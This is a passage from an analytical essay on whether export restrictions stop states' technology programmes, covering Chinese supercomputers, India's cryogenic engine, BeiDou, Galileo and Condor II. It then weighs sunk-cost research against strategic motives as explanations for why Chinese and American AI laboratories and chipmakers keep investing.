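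TaihuLight had little memory for its speed and was slow at moving data. It reached 93 petaflops (93 million billion operations a second) on Linpack, the test used to rank supercomputers, but had slightly less memory than Japan's K computer, which was about a ninth as fast. A processor with too little memory spends much of its time waiting for data. On HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data, TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Scientists could still use TaihuLight for serious work. Feldman reports that three programs run on it were finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, and two of them had sustained 30 to 40 petaflops.

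Tianhe-2 is the better test of the refusal's effect because it was the machine that lost its supply. Its operators had expected to reach about 100 petaflops with Intel's chips. The National University of Defense Technology, which built the machine, presented a Chinese accelerator to replace them in July 2015, so it too must have started work before the refusal. It planned the upgrade for 2016, but the upgraded machine did not enter the rankings until June 2018. It reached 61 petaflops and still used Intel's older general-purpose processors alongside the Chinese accelerators. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by about two years and left the machine much slower than planned, but the project continued.

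China kept building larger supercomputers. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* describes how the successor to TaihuLight reached exascale, or a billion billion operations a second, with chipmaking technology well behind the leading edge. A state can do this by using more chips and more electricity. It needs only one such machine, and scientists will wait their turn to use it. An AI laboratory also has to answer millions of users quickly and cheaply, so slow or expensive chips handicap it much more.

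### India's cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do, but the hydrogen must stay below about −253°C. India wanted one for the upper stage of a rocket that could carry communications satellites to high orbits. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy two engines from the Soviet company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more.

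In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations. It said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. India replied that an engine needing such cold fuel was no use in a missile that has to be ready to launch. Russia, which by then wanted to cooperate with the American space programme, suspended the technology transfer in 1993 and sold India seven finished engines instead. India began developing its own version in 1994.

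The Russian engines let India fly the rocket from 2001 while it worked on a replacement. The first Indian engine failed in flight in April 2010, and the next one succeeded on 5 January 2014, almost 22 years after the sanctions. It performed about as well as the Russian engine, but that engine was based on a 1960s design for the Soviet Moon programme, so India had caught up with technology about half a century old.

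Other factors besides sanctions delayed India's cryogenic engine. In late 1994 Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the project, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. India could also pay the European company Arianespace to launch its heavier satellites, which made the engine less urgent. Cryogenic technology is difficult, so ISRO might have needed years to master it even with Russian instructors.

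The work led to a larger engine of India's own design, which first flew in 2017. Rockets with that engine sent a lander to the Moon in 2023 and launched 72 satellites for the British company OneWeb, which had lost its Russian launches after the invasion of Ukraine. But ISRO paid the American company SpaceX to launch a 4.7-tonne communications satellite in November 2024, because its own rocket could not carry it.

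### BeiDou and Galileo

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it can still deny the signal in a particular region. China and the European Union each decided to build their own system. The United States had not clearly cut off either of them, so they were responding to a possible restriction.

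China's government approved BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 1994, and a Chinese engineer had proposed a similar system in the 1980s. The programme therefore predates the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, to which Chinese accounts often trace it. During that crisis, the army reportedly lost track of two test missiles because of a disrupted GPS signal, though no independent source has confirmed this. The incident, if it happened, could have persuaded leaders to pay for a larger system. The first satellites were launched in 2000 and provided a basic service around China. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and the world by 2020.

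The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, partly for independence and partly because it hoped European companies would win a share of a growing market. In December 2001 the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object. European governments released €450 million for development three months later. They hoped to have the system working by 2008, but the companies that were supposed to share the cost could not agree on terms, and in 2007 the EU decided to pay the full cost itself. Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016.

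GPS became more useful to civilians in 2000, when the United States stopped degrading the signal. Europeans then had less need to build a more accurate substitute, but they went ahead anyway. This suggests that they cared about controlling the system at least as much as about its quality. In the continuation rule, a free foreign service lowers the commercial value (V) of a domestic one but can leave its strategic value (R) almost unchanged.

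Both systems now match GPS for most civilian purposes, and an ordinary phone combines signals from all three. When a fault shut down Galileo's services for about six days in July 2019, most users did not notice because their devices fell back on GPS and the other systems.

### Continuing, catching up and gaining

People often cite TaihuLight or BeiDou to argue that denying technology fails. "Fails" could mean that the state continued its programme, that it caught up with the foreign product, or that it ended up better off for having tried. The table lists these results separately. A programme counts as having caught up only if its product was comparable to the best foreign one at the time it arrived, which is a harder test than matching the product originally withheld.

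| Programme | Continued? | Caught up? | Gained from the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Ryad computers | Yes | No, the lag grew | More and better computers than before, but poorly used |
| Tianhe-2 upgrade | Yes | No, it arrived late and slower than planned | Experience with Chinese accelerators |
| Sunway TaihuLight | Yes, but it did not depend on the denied chips | In speed, but not in memory | Useful science, little commercial business |
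| India's cryogenic engine | Yes | It matched the engine India was denied, but not the best launchers | Its own launches and some foreign customers |
| BeiDou | Yes | Yes, about 26 years after approval | Military independence and a large domestic industry |
| Galileo | Yes | Yes, about 17 years after the proposal | Independence and better accuracy when combined with GPS |

The speed of progress in each field explains much of the difference in the middle column. Rocket engines and navigation signals improve slowly, so a state that arrives twenty years late can still have a competitive product. Computers improved so fast that even a perfect copy was out of date by the time it was finished. If performance for a given price doubles every two years and a copy takes eight years, the copy offers a sixteenth of the performance that the leader then sells at the same price. Frontier AI is more like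 computers in this respect.

The last column is the least certain because it depends on what the state would otherwise have done with the money. A hypothetical €10 billion navigation system that would prevent €100 billion of losses if GPS were lost is worth building purely as insurance only if the chance of that loss is above 10 per cent, and nobody knows the real chance. Galileo also makes everyday positioning more accurate, which strengthens the case for building it, but Europe could have spent the same engineers' time on something that GPS did not already provide for free.

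India's gains are clearer, since it sells launches that it could not otherwise offer. But if India had received the Russian technology in the 1990s, it would probably have had its own engine years earlier and could have developed the larger one sooner. A state can gain a great deal from its response to a restriction and still be worse off than it would have been without the restriction.

### Condor II and other abandoned programmes

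The six programmes in the table became well known largely because they produced something, so the table overstates how often states continue. Argentina's Condor II programme, for example, was discontinued. It aimed to build a ballistic missile that could carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres, and the Argentine air force also presented the technology as a route to launching satellites. Egypt and Iraq helped fund the programme, and European companies supplied much of the expertise.

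In 1987 seven Western governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, and parts and expert help became harder to get. In 1988 American officials arrested members of a ring that was smuggling missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt withdrew. Argentina's economy collapsed in 1989, with annual inflation above 3,000 per cent. President Carlos Menem, who took office that July, wanted American support and foreign loans. He suspended the missile project in 1990 and cancelled it in 1991. The government later sent major components abroad to be destroyed.

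Supply controls, lost partners, an empty treasury and American diplomatic pressure all worked against Condor II, so its end can't be attributed to the controls alone. In the continuation rule, the controls lowered the chance of success (p) and raised the cost to complete (C) just as the sponsor ran out of money. Menem also had something to gain by stopping, which Chinese AI laboratories do not. Argentina ended the missile programme but redirected part of the work to civilian space. It founded a civilian space agency in 1991, which took over the missile's facilities and built satellites with NASA.

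South Africa abandoned a space launcher in 1993 in similar circumstances. The United States had imposed missile sanctions, the rocket had little prospect of attracting paying customers, and the government was trying to end the country's isolation.

India also had an economic crisis in 1991 and needed help from the International Monetary Fund, but it kept developing its engine. It had advantages that Argentina lacked. Russia still sold it finished engines, a civilian agency with public support ran the programme, and India had a steady need to launch its own communications satellites. US sanctions on ISRO also expired after two years without requiring India to give up the engine. Argentina's air force had lost much of its political influence after the Falklands War and the end of military rule, and it had no partner willing to pay for the missile once Egypt and Iraq were no longer involved.

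## Do sunk costs or strategic motives keep restricted projects going?

Argentina cancelled Condor II after years of spending, while India kept working on its cryogenic engine for two decades. One common explanation for why a restricted project continues is that its sponsor can't bear to write off the money already spent. Another is that the sponsor still wants what the project would provide, such as security, independence or a lead over a rival. The second explanation fits frontier AI laboratories better, although some may continue simply because they expect to make money. Both explanations fit China's chip factories.

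The two explanations lead to different predictions. If sunk costs keep projects going, then of two projects with the same prospects and remaining costs, the one that has already cost more should be more likely to continue. Projects should also be less likely to continue under a new leader, who has no past decision to defend. If strategic motives keep projects going, continuation should depend on how threatened the sponsor feels and whether it can get an acceptable substitute, regardless of how much it has spent. A new leader who sees the same threat should then continue the project.

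### Experiments on responsibility and past spending

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a struggling company. About half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. The others were told that a colleague had already chosen. Staw then told the students how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to split between the two divisions.

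In an experiment described in *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students divided new money between two divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. Students who had chosen that division themselves gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0 per cent if it had done well. Students who had not made the choice gave a failing division significantly less. This became the classic evidence for "escalation of commitment", or putting more into a failing course of action. But the first investment was the same for every student, so the experiment tests the effect of responsibility rather than the amount spent. *Escalation Bias* also points out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, so neither choice was clearly a mistake.

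Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Armstrong's team adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising and product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, the students gave their original choice 54.1 per cent of the money after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) used Staw's own scenario in Polish, also with 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's replication database lists this failure alongside one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

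In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of a university theatre's season tickets to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They excluded six buyers who had come as couples. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half.

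The ticket experiment used real money, but its evidence is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the effect of price was significant only in one-sided comparisons for the first half of the season. People who got a $7 discount went about as often as those who got a $2 discount, although they had paid much less.

Arkes and Blumer found a far larger effect with an imaginary aircraft. They told 48 students that their company had completed 90 per cent of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor brought out a better one. Of these students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. Of 60 students asked about spending $1 million to start such a project, 10 would have spent it. In a repeat of the experiment, students with an unfinished plane put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, and the others at 34 per cent. Past spending may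 therefore make a sponsor more willing to lose money and also raise its forecast of success, which would inflate p in the continuation rule.

### Money spent or work nearly finished?

The unfinished aircraft had cost a lot, but it was also nearly done. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the money spent and the degree of completion separately. In their second experiment, 226 business students read a version of the aircraft scenario and estimated how likely they would be to authorise another $1 million. The table shows their average answers, in per cent.

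| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40.4 | 58.8 |
| $9 million | 38.7 | 58.0 |

Being nearly finished raised willingness to continue by almost 20 points, while an extra $8 million of past spending made no detectable difference. Responsibility for the original decision didn't matter either. Conlon and Garland's first experiment, with 582 students and a different product, also found that completion affected answers to this question and that money spent had no significant effect.

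Conlon and Garland suggest that people come to want to finish a project for its own sake, which would be no more rational than honouring sunk costs. But their scenario did not say how much finishing would cost. A student who reads that a project is 90 per cent complete can reasonably assume that there is little left to spend, so some of the effect may be a sensible response to that low cost.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, still find that past spending matters. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) linked both sunk costs and personal responsibility to more escalation. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) combined nearly 100 results and found that sunk costs affected the use of things already bought, such as theatre tickets, and decisions to continue unfinished projects. However, in many of the original studies, past spending and completion rise together, and pooling the results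 can't separate their effects. Most of the studies also used imaginary money.

Tests with real stakes give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from a general tendency to overvalue what one owns, which leaves a sizeable part for the effort already spent. But in an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, described in Economics and Business Review, participants showed the sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse effect in a task with real choices.

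### From students to boards and ministries

A company has accountants and a board to question its managers' decisions, but it also has executives with reputations to protect. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* provides the best evidence on whether sunk costs still matter in companies. He studied American takeovers in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between signing and completion, the buyer ended up paying more for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying.

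Guenzel then found that buyers were 8 to 9 per cent less likely to later sell an acquisition at the 75th percentile of these chance cost increases than one at the 25th. This is a relative change, so if buyers eventually sold 20 in 100 of the cheaper acquisitions, they would sell about 18 in 100 of the costlier ones. Market movements after completion, which did not change the price, had no such effect. Neither did movements before completion in deals with a price fixed in dollars.

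The effect shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had made the acquisition left. This supports the prediction about new leaders, but at least half of the effect remained. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon also found conditional support, in a working organisation, for having different people make the first and later decisions. Replacing the person in charge therefore seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

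Guenzel studied firms that already owned a working business, so we can't infer from the result how a firm would treat an unfinished project. The chance differences in price were also fairly small, and a larger loss might have a larger effect. But an effect of the size Guenzel found could only change decisions that were already close, so it could not by itself explain why all six of the Chinese laboratories examined earlier kept training models.

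Governments are harder to study because no one randomly assigns their costs. Politicians do use sunk-cost arguments. In 1981 Senator Jim Sasser defended an unfinished canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by saying that stopping would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer note that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected the argument to persuade people. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing sunk-cost cases in organisations probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition.

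Although the sunk-cost error is often called the "Concorde fallacy", Britain faced a future cost if it stopped work on the supersonic airliner. Its new government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and government lawyers warned that France could sue. It made sense to take into account the damages Britain might have had to pay.

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

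In the earlier worked example, finishing the restricted project was worth −6, because its expected value was 36 and 42 was left to pay. Suppose the sponsor spends 22 of the 42 anyway and learns nothing that changes the project's prospects. Only 20 is then left to pay, so finishing is worth 16. The sponsor should finish, even though it would have been better not to spend the 22.

The right decision changes well before that point. Once the sponsor has spent 6, the remaining cost is 36, which is exactly what the project is worth. So if slightly more than 6 has been spent, whether through a subsidy or by mistake, the sponsor has a good reason to pay for the rest.

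Project managers can use sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, he expected to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which it is if it relies only on the money already spent. But a half-built power station can also be much cheaper to finish than a new one is to build.

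Resale value also affects whether a sponsor should continue. Suppose the sponsor with 20 left to pay could sell its equipment for 25 today, but for nothing once the project is finished. It should sell, because finishing is worth only 16 after the remaining payment. If the equipment would sell for only 2 today, the sponsor should finish. A chip factory built around one manufacturing process has few possible buyers, while an AI laboratory can sell or rent out its chips. The same past spending therefore gives a chipmaker more reason to continue than it gives an AI laboratory.

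McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to consider past spending because of what it reveals, how it affects reputation, and limits on money and time. For example, a new minister who inherits an expensive programme may reasonably assume that the previous minister knew something good about it. A laboratory that has used most of its budget may have enough left to finish its current model but not to start a better one.

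Concern for reputation can give a manager good reason to continue a project even when doing so is wasteful for the employer. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe a manager who buys expensive equipment, learns of a cheaper alternative and refuses to switch. Refusing protects the manager's career if switching would reveal a poor decision that only the manager knows about. Observers may also reward persistence. In one set of experiments, they entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had stuck with a failing course than to those who had given up.

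A government under restrictions may also worry that cancelling a project could convince its rivals that restrictions work and encourage them to impose more. This strategic motive grows with how publicly the government has committed itself, and big commitments usually cost more. A correlation between past spending and persistence would therefore not by itself show that officials were making the sunk-cost error.

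### Past spending at AI laboratories

The unfinished-aircraft example fits frontier AI poorly because each new model costs much more than the last. Woodward and Rogoyski cite cost growth of 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a laboratory that trains one frontier model a year will have spent 40 to 71 per cent as much on all its earlier runs combined as it will spend on the next one, whereas the sponsor of the imaginary aircraft had already spent nine times the remaining cost. A race to stay at the frontier also never reaches 90 per cent completion, though an individual training run or data centre does.

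Several decisions by AI companies go against the sunk-cost explanation. Kai-Fu Lee abandoned 01.AI's strategy of building ever larger models, even though his personal responsibility for it should have made him reluctant to do so. Adept also gave up, despite the $414 million investors had put in. These companies were short of money, so they may have wanted to continue but been unable to. Still, past spending was clearly not enough to keep them going.

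Yandex was in a better position to choose. After years of training its own models, it reportedly gave up the most expensive stage of training once acceptable open weights were available for free, as the strategic explanation predicts. Sber could use the same weights but says it still trains from scratch, probably because training by a state-controlled bank has more strategic value. But the two companies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

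Alibaba's change of chief executive is a rough test of whether a new leader keeps a project going. Eddie Wu took over in September 2023, a few months after the company launched its first Qwen model. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. A leader continuing only to justify past spending would have had little reason to plan such an increase. But Wu was one of Alibaba's founders rather than an outsider, and worldwide demand for AI had grown enormously. Expected profit is enough to explain his decision without any strategic motive.

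The evidence on Chinese chipmaking fits both sunk costs and strategic motives. The third round of the national chip fund was about as large as the first two combined, but the fund's past spending and American restrictions had both increased by then. When officials held back the H200s, they may have wanted to protect an industry they had already paid for, or they may have expected another cutoff. Their exception for training somewhat favours the strategic explanation, because Chinese chips are the poorest substitute there. Fujian Jinhua's return is just as ambiguous, since its factory would have been relatively cheap to finish.

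### What governments and laboratories say they want

China's leaders gave strategic reasons for developing AI years before the broad chip controls and before any Chinese laboratory had spent heavily on large language models, so there was little spending to justify. In a 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and said other major countries treated it as a matter of national security. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, that China must keep core AI technologies firmly in its own hands.

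Official language later became more specific. At another Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and a concentrated effort to master advanced chips and basic software. That October, the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. We would expect this if the controls had raised the strategic value of domestic technology, but AI had also become far more important since 2018, so the timing can't prove that they did.

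The same documents also give economic reasons. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for China's core AI industry by 2030, and recent policy has emphasised using AI throughout the economy. China could achieve both aims without having the world's best model.

Founders give more varied reasons. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also said China should contribute original research instead of always following others. National ambition clearly motivated him in part, but he emphasized curiosity and scientific standing more than security. Lee, by contrast, stressed the strategic importance of very large models to China, even while explaining why 01.AI would not build them.

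In the United States, the idea that someone else will build powerful AI anyway is older than the chip controls. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI that December. The project had no past spending, so sunk costs cannot explain why it began. The rival, Google, was also American. Anthropic justified its frontier work in 2023 by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders.

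China has since become the rival that American officials mention most. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Companies use the same argument when they want something from the government. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not train on copyrighted material.

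Chinese planners cite foreign AI strategies as a reason to invest, and American officials then cite Chinese investment as a reason to go faster, so each side's argument can sustain the other's. Both governments could be responding sensibly to each other, regardless of what they have already spent. If so, removing one restriction would not be enough to make them slow down, because each would still face the other's project.

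People's stated motives are still weak evidence. A Chinese official who wants a budget has good reason to call a project essential to national security, and an American company can use the threat from China to argue against regulation. Few people will say publicly that they are keeping a project going to avoid embarrassment. The early statements are more convincing than the later ones because the speakers had less spending to defend, but even the early ones may have been partly meant to attract money.

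### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful records would be internal budget papers that give a project's past spending, estimated cost to complete and expected value each time its sponsor decided whether to continue. Researchers could then compare projects that had the same estimated cost to complete and expected value but different past spending. They would need the estimates managers had at the time, since Arkes and Blumer's results suggest that past spending can make forecasts more optimistic.

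Chance price changes could allow a test close to Guenzel's. For example, two data-centre operators might agree to buy the same chips, but one ends up paying more because exchange rates move before payment. If both have the same remaining costs and can resell the chips for the same price, only sunk costs would make the operator that paid more more reluctant to abandon its project. Researchers would also have to check that the higher price had not left that operator with less money to continue.

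Turnover among China's local officials could help test whether sunk costs keep projects going. Many local governments have backed AI data centres since 2023, and the Communist Party regularly moves officials to new posts. If sunk costs matter, a city should become more willing to cancel an unfinished data centre after the official who approved it leaves. The comparison would have to exclude officials who lost their posts because the project was failing.

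An effect as small as Guenzel's would be very hard to detect this way. Suppose sponsors cancel 20 per cent of projects with low past spending and 18.3 per cent of those with high past spending. A simple comparison would need more than 8,000 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are only a few dozen frontier AI laboratories, so studying them could reveal a large sunk-cost effect but could not rule out a small one.

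A chip supply agreement that Washington and Beijing both expected to last would test the strategic explanation more directly. It would reduce the threat of a cutoff, and so the insurance value of a Chinese substitute, without changing past spending on it. If Beijing's motive was mainly security, it should then reduce its support. Continued support would point to sunk costs, or to an industry that had become profitable enough to be worth keeping. The H200 approvals did not provide this test, because Chinese officials had little reason to expect the supply to last.
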